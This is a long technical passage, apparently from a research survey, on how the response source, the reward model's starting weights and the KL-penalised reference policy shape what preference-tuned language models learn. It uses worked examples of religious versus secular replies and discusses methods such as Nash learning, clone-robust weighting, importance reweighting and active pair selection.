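Christian and colleagues also report that the source of the data, meaning the dataset, made little difference. Skywork and Unified Feedback contain different prompts, responses and choices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the response-generating model. Another difference between the datasets could have offset it.

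### What single words can reveal

Scoring single words covers every possible one-word answer, so the result doesn't depend on which replies were sampled, and it works for any public reward model. But people rarely ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever in one word, and preference datasets mostly contain longer answers. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate to score a bare word, and its starting weights probably matter more there than for two ordinary replies about grief. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are.

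Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which a search for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens gave similar patterns. This is some reassurance, but nine tokens is much shorter than a full reply. The pairs of religious and secular replies proposed earlier would be a stronger test.

The same reasoning suggests that the effect of a reward model's starting weights depends on which model generates the responses. If all the responses are secular, the raters never judge religious ones, so the base model's bias can shape how the reward model scores them. Including both kinds lets the raters correct that bias, so two reward models built on different base models should agree more about religious replies. Nobody seems to have tested this.

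### The pull of the reference policy

Suppose now that the reward model is exactly right. The reference policy can still keep the tuned policy away from what raters want. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the formula $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\beta r}$ and compare two replies, $a$ and $b$. The result is

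$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \beta\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

If the reference policy gives a secular reply a probability of 0.9 and a religious reply 0.1, the religious reply starts at odds of 1 to 9. Its reward must be higher by (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β, for the tuned policy to write the two equally often. With β = 1, the required gap is 2.2 points, which means that 90% of raters prefer the religious reply. If the raters are evenly divided, the rewards are equal and the odds stay at 1 to 9 for any β.

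| Raters who prefer the religious reply | Religious share after tuning, β = 1 | Religious share after tuning, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% | 87% |
| 70% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 50% | nearly 100% |

With β = 1, the policy mostly keeps the reference policy's tendencies. With β = 10, it almost always gives the reply that most raters prefer. Neither setting reproduces the raters' split. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use penalties that correspond to a β of 10 to 100.

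This also affects what an experiment on the response source would find. Suppose the reference policy writes religious replies 4% of the time. The reward model at first scores religious and other replies equally, but with data from a new source it learns that 60% of raters prefer the religious ones. After tuning, the religious share rises to about 6% with β = 1, and to about 71% with β = 10. The learned reward changes by the same amount in both cases, so a small change in the policy does not mean that the source had little effect on the reward model.

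### Xiao and colleagues' objection to the penalty

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that this pull is a flaw in the training objective, which better data cannot remove. Their standard is *preference matching*, under which a policy writes each response with probability

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

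If 60% of raters prefer one of two replies, the policy should write it 60% of the time. Ordinary RLHF achieves this only when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1 and the reference policy gives every response the same probability, which no trained language model does. Replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance does not fix this.

They call the extreme case *preference collapse*. When the reference policy gives one of two responses a probability close to zero, the tuned policy almost never writes that response, no matter how many raters prefer it. To see how common such imbalances are, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities. One response was very often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate.

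However, this comparison is between exact strings, and long strings are improbable because of their length alone. If every token has a probability of one half, a reply of 100 tokens is $2^{50}$ times as probable as one of 150 tokens. Any particular religious reply could be vanishingly rare even if religious replies as a group are common. The extreme ratios therefore don't show that the model almost never expresses an opinion. The odds between whole groups of replies are a better measure, and the formula applies to them too if all replies within a group have the same reward.

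To find a better penalty, Xiao and colleagues look for a term $R$ that makes preference matching the best solution when the policy maximises the average of $r(y) + R(\pi(y))$. At the maximum, every response must satisfy

$$r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = \text{constant}$$

Under preference matching, $r(y)$ equals $\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives $(\pi R)' = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$, whose solution is $R = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the result. Averaged over responses, $-\log \pi$ is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its output is. The new objective therefore rewards variety, and it no longer includes the reference policy.

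Taken literally, this produced unnatural text. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, rose from about 7 to over 2,300 for OPT-1.3B, a small model. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and nothing in the objective kept the policy from producing them anymore. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are sufficiently probable under the reference policy, and keep the usual penalty for the rest. The reference policy thus again determines what counts as natural, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A good religious reply that falls below the threshold would still face the usual penalty.

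They measured how far each tuned policy's relative probabilities for pairs of responses were from the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B, the new method reduced this distance from 2.23 to 1.57, or 29%, at one setting of β. But ordinary RLHF did better at another setting, and the reduction is only 13% when each method's best result is compared. For OPT-1.3B, the reduction was 41%. In the comparison that gave 29%, the responses also became more than twice as long and their entropy fell, even though the method is meant to preserve variety. All of these tests compare the policy with a reward model, not with people.

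### Whether the pull is a mistake

In an earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret the same formula more favourably. They treat the reference policy as a prior (what one believes before seeing the evidence) and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, the reference policy is supposed to influence the result, because maximising the reward without it would reduce the model to a narrow set of outputs.

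This is a good defence of the penalty as a way to keep text fluent. It is weaker for values, because a model's habit of answering in secular terms reflects the text it learned from and is little evidence of what a particular group of raters wants. The analogy is also imperfect. In ordinary Bayesian inference, enough evidence eventually outweighs the prior, but here asking a million raters instead of a thousand makes the reward more accurate without giving it more weight, since β stays the same.

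Preference matching removes the reference policy, but this doesn't give a neutral starting point, because the result depends on how one counts responses. If there are ten times as many ways to write a secular reply as a religious one, and all of them have the same reward, a policy that matches preferences over individual responses will write secular replies ten times as often.

Later work tries to keep the reference policy's fluency without so much of its bias. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that penalises text the reference policy finds improbable, with separate weights $a$ and $b$. For two replies, where a share $p$ of raters prefers the one in question, the best policy is

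$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{b/a}\, p^{1/a}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the reference policy's 9-to-1 lean shrinks to about 1.25 to 1. If 60% of raters prefer the religious reply, the trained policy writes it about 55% of the time, far closer to the raters' split than the 14% or 87% from ordinary RLHF. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, however, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a setting between ordinary training and this proportional one, because quality fell as variety increased. They also point out that exaggerating the majority view somewhat can help when raters disagree by mistake rather than because their values differ.

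GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward by giving every response above a quality threshold a bonus that offsets its low probability under the reference policy. In the earlier example, the bonus for the religious reply would be about 2.2/β. All responses above the threshold then become equally likely. This suits a search for varied solutions, but the resulting probabilities don't reflect whether 60% or 95% of raters wanted a particular response.

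Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average reward, with the penalty working against the loss. The second account fits the exaggeration of majorities better, because without the penalty a policy would always write the reply that 51% of raters prefer. But the penalty also carries over the reference policy's own leanings, so weakening it reduces that bias while exaggerating majorities more.

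Abandoning reward scores may not help either. Some methods instead tune the policy through a game in which it tries to write responses that beat an opponent's. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee exact preference matching in general, even if the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

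### Varying the three jobs separately

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing experiment, in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each combination they used both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method with a separate reward model. The tuned models then chose what to say in awkward situations, such as when a friend asks about a bad cake. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

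UltraFeedback made both Qwen and Llama more informative, and the Anthropic data made both kinder. But Qwen remained more informative than Llama throughout, and the two did not converge. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model may matter more than the choice of dataset.

The PPO half of the experiment separates the effect of the starting policy from that of the reward, because every policy trained with the same reward model. The datasets could therefore influence the PPO policies only through the prompts and an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning, so it is less surprising that the base model mattered more. In the DPO half, the starting model supplies both the policy and the implied reward, so their effects cannot be separated. Neither half isolates the effect of the response source, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and raters.

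A fuller design would assign each job to either Llama or Gemma independently, which gives eight combinations.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The model that writes the candidates | Prompts, rater pool, starting weights, policy | The source effect |
| The reward model's starting weights | Candidates, raters' choices, policy | Bias inherited by the reward model |
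| The starting and reference policy | The trained reward model | Bias the policy keeps from before tuning |

Each difference appears four times, once for every combination of the other two jobs, and their average is the overall effect. Variation among the four can show how the jobs interact. For example, if the starting weights matter less with one source than with the other, the raters probably had more opportunity to correct the reward model with that source. The model being tuned also wrote the candidates in four of the eight combinations, so comparing these with the other four estimates the effect of on-policy data.

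Raters do the same amount of work as in a plain comparison of two sources, because they only judge the candidates. Their choices can train reward models with either set of starting weights, and each reward model can be used to tune either policy. One rater pool would require four reward models and eight policies, and adding a second pool with different values would double both numbers. Repeating everything with five random seeds to measure the noise floor would bring the totals to 40 reward models and 80 policies.

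Running only half of the eight combinations would save computing but could give misleading results. If researchers kept only the four in which Gemma has one job or all three, an apparent source effect could arise because a reward model works better with a policy from its own family. Such interactions are plausible enough to justify running all eight.

A better way to economize is to train no policies at first. The smallest version worth running has two rater pools, two sources and two sets of starting weights, which makes eight reward models before repeats. It needs no more human judgments than the earlier two-pool, two-source design. Christian and colleagues used models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and updated only a small set of added weights, so the training should be affordable.

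Researchers can then estimate the reference policy's part by sampling many replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from each reference policy and giving each a weight of $e^{\beta r(y_k)}$. The predicted share of religious replies after tuning is

$$\frac{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{religious}} e^{\beta r(y_k)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta r(y_k)}}$$

This works best when β is small. With β = 10, a few top-scoring replies may carry nearly all the weight, and real training may stop well short of the ideal solution whatever the value of β. Researchers would still need to tune some policies to check the predictions, starting with the combinations where the two sources give the most different results. If the reward models from devout and secular raters differ more with one source than with the other, and this holds for both sets of starting weights, a leaning inherited from one base model is unlikely to explain the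 result.

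## Ways to make the result depend less on the response source

If an experiment shows that the response source changes what a model learns, developers can change how they collect raters' choices or how they use the choices they already have. Neither approach can show what raters think of a kind of reply the source never wrote.

Several of these methods address the problem in the 100-rater example, where how often the stiff reply appeared determined whether the religious or the warm secular reply ranked first.

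### Learning each comparison separately

A *preference model* reads the prompt and two replies and predicts the probability that a random rater prefers the first, whereas a reward model scores one reply at a time. Munos and colleagues argue that this makes a preference model much less sensitive to the source. For any pair of replies, the best prediction is the share of raters who prefer the first, which doesn't depend on how often the pair came up or what else the source wrote. With enough data and a flexible enough network, a preference model would learn the 100 raters' splits of 55%, 60% and 95% from either source.

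Munos and colleagues concede that the source can still matter when data is limited or the network is imperfect, because the preference model predicts better where it has more comparisons. With the source that seldom writes the stiff reply, only about 38 of every 1,000 comparisons between different replies pair the religious reply with the stiff one. The estimate of how raters split between those two has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with under 3 if the source writes all three replies equally often. Munos and colleagues also suggest starting the preference model from a language model that already answers questions about which of two replies is better. That model's initial predictions could then fill in for missing comparisons, much as a reward model's starting weights do.

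### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback* tunes a policy on these predicted probabilities without turning them into scores. It looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random rater prefers a reply from $\pi$ to a reply from $\pi'$. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching to another policy. It wins at least half the time against every other policy.

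In the 100-rater example, the religious reply beats each of the others, so the equilibrium policy always produces it, whichever source supplied the data. If raters' preferences form a cycle with equal margins, the policy produces the three replies equally often.

Munos and colleagues give an example of how Nash learning can suit a divided pool of raters. Three groups each have an opinion about only one pair of replies, and together these opinions form a cycle. Suppose the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the pool. Maximising a fitted reward without a penalty leads to a policy that always writes the same reply, but that reply would change if the smallest group became slightly larger than the others. Nash learning gives the three replies shares of 35%, 35% and 30%, which change gradually with the sizes of the groups.

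Nash learning favours majorities, though. If one reply wins every head-to-head vote, a model trained this way always writes it, so the 40 raters who put the religious reply last would get it every time. Standard fitting ranks replies by their average win rate, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes as favouring broadly acceptable replies over polarising ones. Developers who want that kind of compromise could still use a preference model to calculate each reply's average predicted win rate against a list of replies they choose. The result would still depend on the list, but they would have chosen it deliberately.

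In practice, Nash learning also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. So if developers replace both the response source and the reference policy, the result can change even if the preference model doesn't.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries, with PaLM 2, a large language model, as the judge. The policy and an opponent each generate a summary, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of the policy's chance of winning. The opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the original model. The best version beat a policy from ordinary RLHF in about 60% of comparisons, while a policy trained only against the original model lost to the RLHF policy about 85% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't entirely fair, because Nash learning used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, and the two may differ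 in quality. They also didn't vary the response source, so only theory supports the claim that Nash learning is less sensitive to it.

### Guarantees about average utility

Gölz and colleagues also calculate the distortion of Nash learning, the worst-case ratio of achievable to delivered average utility. They compare each method with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference policy. A rater with utilities $u_i$ and $u_j$ for two replies prefers the first with probability $\sigma(k(u_i - u_j))$, where a larger $k$ means more reliable choices. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

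$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

For $k = 5$, the reliability level in the earlier example, this is 2.53, which matches the minimum for any method that uses one comparison per rater.

The proof relies on the Nash policy winning at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues convert this win rate into a statement about utility by bounding the logistic curve between straight lines. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is $k/4$, and its average slope from a difference of 0 to a difference of 1 is $\sigma(k) - \tfrac12$. The formula above is the ratio of these slopes. The argument does not depend on which source is used, so the guarantee holds for any source that gives every pair some chance of appearing.

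For RLHF without a penalty, the corresponding upper bound is the square of this ratio, or about 6.4 for $k = 5$. A penalty makes exponential growth possible, which happens when the source mostly writes a reply that the reference policy hardly ever writes.

For example, suppose $k = 5$ and 97% of raters assign replies $a$, $b$ and $c$ utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1. The other 3% assign 1 to $b$ and 0 to both $a$ and $c$. If the source writes $c$ 99% of the time and $a$ and $b$ 0.5% each, raters judge $a$ and $b$ almost entirely against $c$. Reply $b$ wins 3.6% of its comparisons with $c$, mostly because of the small group that strongly prefers it, while $a$ wins 3.2%. The fitted reward therefore ranks $b$ above $a$, although the average utility is 0.19 for $a$ and only 0.03 for $b$. If the reference policy almost never writes $c$ and the penalty is strong, the policy can only shift between $a$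 and $b$, so it moves to $b$. The misranking would do little harm if the policy could learn to write $c$, which has the highest reward.

A developer could reduce this risk by having the reference policy write the candidate responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much this would improve the guarantee for RLHF.

Nash learning's guaranteed limit on distortion still holds when the two replies in a pair aren't drawn independently, but RLHF has no such limit in that case. Pairing a model's best sample with its worst makes the replies dependent, as does the prompt for diverse values that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used. Using a source that reveals more of what raters want may therefore be a reason to change the fitting method too.

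Even with a distortion of 2.53, a policy could deliver as little as 40% of the achievable utility. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a policy can meet it and still serve a minority badly.

### Near-duplicate replies

A language model often writes the same answer in many slightly different ways. Raters treat these almost identically, so ten versions that each make up 1% of the source's output affect the fit in the same way as one reply that makes up 10%. Gölz and colleagues use this equivalence to replace a source that favours one reply with a source that draws evenly from a list containing many copies of that reply.

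In the 100-rater example, suppose the source draws evenly from a list with one version of each reply. The warm secular reply ranks first, with an average win rate of 63%. Adding six paraphrases of it, so that it has seven versions in a list of nine, lowers its average win rate to 54.4%. The religious reply stays at 55% and now ranks first. The warm reply had led because it easily beat the stiff reply, and the paraphrases made the stiff reply a smaller share of the list.

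*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a property that would rule this out. A fitting method is *robust to approximate clones* if adding a reply very similar to an existing one barely changes the existing scores, and the two similar replies get almost the same score. More precisely, for any tolerance $\delta$ there is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a reply within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing score by more than $\delta$. The definition assumes that the data match the raters' true preferences, so the new reply adds no new information.

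Standard fitting fails this test because it ranks replies by their average win rate over the list. Each added copy of a reply adds a term to that average, however similar it is to the original.

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each reply a weight. They represent replies as points in a space, using embeddings, and define a reply's weight $w(y)$ as the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other reply in the list. The new method minimises

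$$-\sum_{y,\,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$, and the last term keeps the scores from becoming extreme. They illustrate the weights with a square that has replies at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of one corner reply leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change.

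This method is provably robust to approximate clones if raters' opinions change smoothly across the space. Its fitted reward ranks replies by their average win rate, weighted by $w$ instead of the source's frequencies.

To test the weighting, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained reward models on one dataset with extra near-duplicate descriptions and one without. With standard fitting, the near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, but with the weights, the averages stayed about the same. The test used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues note that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide as sharply by topic as the ones they used.

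The weights reduce the influence of how often the source produces each kind of reply, but they depend on the embedding. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers still have to decide when two replies count as similar. An embedding that mostly reflects wording could treat two replies about grief as near-duplicates even if only one mentions prayer, a difference raters would find important. And if the source never wrote a religious reply, the weight for the part of the space where religious replies belong goes to the nearest secular ones.

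Under Nash learning, adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change how often the policy gives each answer. But Halpern and colleagues report that approximate copies can change the result, however close they are to the original.

### Reweighting old comparisons

*Importance weighting* adjusts data from one distribution to estimate the results that data from another would have given. In the 100-rater example, a developer with data from the source that rarely writes the stiff reply could weight each comparison involving that reply 24.5 times as heavily as a comparison between the other two. The fitted reward would then approach the one fitted to data from the source that writes all three equally often. But the result would be noisier, because a few judgments would have a large influence.

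Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to a policy that changes during training. The reward model learns from replies by the original model, but as tuning proceeds it has to score replies that look less and less like them. Their method has these steps:

1. The original model $\pi_1$ writes pairs of replies, raters choose between them, and a reward model learns from the choices.
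2. Reinforcement learning tunes the policy on this reward for a while, which gives a new policy $\pi_i$.
3. Each labelled pair gets a weight that reflects how much more likely the new policy is to write it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_i(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y^- \mid x)}$$

4. A new reward model learns from the same choices with these weights.
5. Tuning continues with the new reward model, and the penalty now applies to distance from $\pi_i$ instead of $\pi_1$.

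Steps 3 to 5 can then be repeated without collecting new replies or labels. The raters' probability of choosing $y^+$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so it cancels. This requires each rater to judge a given pair the same way whichever model wrote it. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, if the weights have an upper limit, the weighted reward model approaches the best available fit for the new policy's replies as the amount of data grows. The higher that limit, the weaker the guarantee for a given amount of data.

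The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. An existing reward model, rather than human raters, labeled the training pairs and judged the results. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the tuned model's response to the dataset's reference response.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | With correction, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
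| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and about 3 points for the chatbot. With GPT-4.1 nano as the labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Only the first row is an average over several runs.

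Much of the gain may come from moving the penalty's reference point rather than from the weights. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The new reward models therefore added about 1 to 4 points, and the standard deviation between runs in the main experiment was 2 to 3 points.

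The small contribution makes sense given how strongly Ackermann and colleagues had to flatten the weights. The probability of a long reply can differ hugely between models, so a few pairs would dominate training if the raw weights were used. They raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.014. This keeps training stable but barely corrects for the source of the responses.

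The method also needs the probability that the original model assigned to each reply. Developers have this if they generated the replies themselves with an open model. They usually don't have it for public datasets that mix replies from many models, or for replies from a closed model.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible reply some probability, so the ratio always exists. That no longer holds if developers use top-p sampling, which sets some probabilities to zero. Even without top-p sampling, a religious reply with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being generated will probably be missing from a small dataset. Reweighting can't fix this because it only changes how much influence the existing comparisons have.

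### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating replies is cheap compared with paying people to judge them, so developers can generate many per prompt and send raters only the pairs that would be most informative for training.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out which pairs those are for DPO. They prove that with $n$ comparisons, the tuned policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is, up to constant factors, at least and at most

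$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$$

where $D$ is the plan for choosing pairs. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the planned comparisons reveal about each direction in which the model's parameters could change. The matrix $I$ describes how much each direction matters to the final policy, and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the result over all directions. A plan does badly if it neglects a direction that matters.

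Suppose replies differ only in warmth and religious content, both matter equally, and each comparison gives information about only one of them. If a share $p$ of the comparisons concerns religion, the trace is $\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}$. It equals 4 when the comparisons are evenly split and about 101 when only 1% concern religion. Producing an equally good policy therefore takes about 25 times as many labels with the 1% share as with the even split.

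The ideal plan depends on the parameters that training is supposed to find, so Han and colleagues calculate the plan from the original model's parameters instead. They prove that this works almost as well when the tuned model stays close to the original.

In simulations, this plan performed nearly as well as the ideal one. Choosing replies in proportion to the original model's probabilities, which resembles ordinary sampling, did poorly and hardly improved with more labels. The simulated model wrote a few replies very often, so most comparisons repeated the same information.

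Han and colleagues also tuned real language models. With GPT-2-large and film reviews, they chose one pair from eight replies to each of 175 prompts. Policies trained on these pairs balanced positive sentiment and closeness to the original model better than policies trained on arbitrary pairs. With Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they selected about half of 160,800 existing pairs. GPT-4.1 then compared the tuned model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. The tuned model won more often than a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs.

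Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use the answers so far to choose each new pair. Many earlier methods ask about the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun argue that if the whole range of plausible differences is above zero, the winner is already clear, and another label would be more useful on a pair whose winner is still in doubt. Their method minimises the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the uncertainty in the score difference to the true size of that difference, which directs labels towards pairs with close scores.

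This makes sense if the aim is to predict every majority correctly, but it can take many judgments when raters are divided. Establishing which side leads in a 51–49 split takes about 100 times as many as in a 60–40 split. In a near-tie, raters may be indifferent between two secular replies, or half may strongly want a religious reply and half a secular one. More labels would make the figure near 50% more precise but wouldn't show which kind of tie it is. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, choosing two replies that were both likely to be the best also gave worse results than choosing at random.

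Both plans assume that a single set of scores fits the raters' choices. If none does, choosing pairs differently also changes which scores fit best, so the plan becomes another source of the problem it was meant to solve. Developers could avoid this by training a preference model on the selected pairs, because its target doesn't depend on how often each pair appears.

The pool of replies also has to contain the relevant differences. Han and colleagues make this assumption explicit, since a model learns little from comparisons of near-identical replies, no matter how many labels developers buy. Pair selection would work best with a source that already covers the values of interest, such as one that uses negatively correlated sampling.

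### When the tuned policy writes the next candidates

Developers often repeat the process. The tuned policy generates new candidates, raters judge them, and another round of training begins. The response source therefore changes every round, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same. Developers may also replace the reference policy with the newly tuned one.

Chen and colleagues study such loops for IPO. They vary how many of the next candidates come from the tuned policy and how far the reference policy moves towards the tuned one. They prove that when updates are aggressive and most candidates come from the tuned policy, that policy can oscillate without settling if the raters' preferences form a cycle. If the preferences are strongly transitive, it can collapse onto very few replies. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and find similar behaviour in DPO.

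A simplified loop, built from the IPO solution given earlier, shows how these outcomes arise. In round $t$,

$$\mu_t = (1-\lambda)\,\mu_0 + \lambda\,\pi_t, \qquad \pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_0^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_t^{\,\alpha}\;e^{\beta P\mu_t}$$

where $\mu_0$ is a fixed source, $\pi_0$ is the original reference policy, $\lambda$ is the share of candidates from the current policy, and $\alpha$ is how far the reference policy moves towards it. With $\alpha = 0$ the reference never changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ the latest policy replaces it every round.

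**Oscillation.** Take the cycle described earlier, in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The original reference policy and the fixed source both write the three replies equally often. When the policy favours A, most of the new comparisons are against A, so C does well and the next policy favours C. Then B does well against C, and so on. Whether these swings die out depends on the settings. Close to equal shares, they shrink if

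$$\lambda\beta < 10.4\,\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$$

and grow if $\lambda\beta$ is larger.

When the reference policy is fixed and all candidates come from the current policy, the policy soon returns to equal shares at β = 5. At β = 20, with starting shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, it writes a single reply 94% of the time by the fifth round, and a different reply dominates in each later round. Taking half the candidates from the fixed source doubles the threshold for β to 20.8, so the policy settles at β = 20. If the latest policy fully replaces the reference, the right-hand side is zero, so the swings grow whenever any candidates come from the policy.

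**Concentration.** A fixed source does less to prevent collapse. Suppose there are only two replies, one secular and one religious, and 60% of raters prefer the secular one. Its average win rate is 0.1 higher than the religious reply's, whatever mixture of the two the source writes. With β = 5, each round adds 0.5 to the secular reply's log odds relative to that round's reference policy. The table shows the share of secular replies, starting from an even split.

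| Reference policy | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes (α = 0) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Moves halfway (α = 0.5) | 62% | 72% | 73% |
| Replaced every round (α = 1) | 62% | 92% | 99.3% |

These figures are the same whether the candidates come from a fixed source, the current policy or both. When the latest policy replaces the reference, each round builds on the last. Ten rounds with β = 5 then have the same effect as one round with β = 50, and the policy almost never writes a reply that 40% of raters prefer.

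With more than two replies, the source affects how quickly the policy concentrates. In the earlier example of two good replies and a terrible one, the good replies' average win rates differed by 0.027 when 90% of the source's replies were terrible. That difference can rise to 0.231 as the policy stops writing terrible replies and supplies more of the candidates. A fixed source prevents this rise, but small advantages can still accumulate through the reference policy.

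Keeping the original reference policy limits concentration. In this loop, the odds between two replies can never move by more than a factor of $e^{\beta}$ from where they started, or about 150 for β = 5. If the reference moves part of the way, the limit becomes $e^{\beta/(1-\alpha)}$. However, the policy also keeps more of the original model's leanings, which may not match what raters want.

Chen and colleagues also tested their theory on the cyclic and strongly transitive preference matrices they built from HelpSteer, and report results consistent with it. Those matrices reflect conflicts between qualities rather than between people, so the results show how the loop behaves under given preferences but not how often real rater pools have cyclic preferences.

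Munos and colleagues note that when the policy's replies change between rounds, developers have to relearn a reward model, but they can keep a preference model and add new comparisons to it. There is also a convergence proof for the version of Nash learning whose opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the original model. With suitable step sizes, its distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of updates, even when preferences are cyclic. The proof assumes exact preferences and a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately, which no language model can do.

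The benchmark results in *SIMPLEMIX* suggest that mixing fixed and new candidates may be worthwhile for other reasons. But those results come from a single round of training, so they can't show whether the replies a minority prefers would still appear after ten rounds. Developers can check this by sampling replies from the policy after every round and tracking how often each outlook appears. If the share of religious replies keeps falling while the raters' choices between religious and secular replies stay the same, the training loop is causing the decline, not a change in the raters' opinions.
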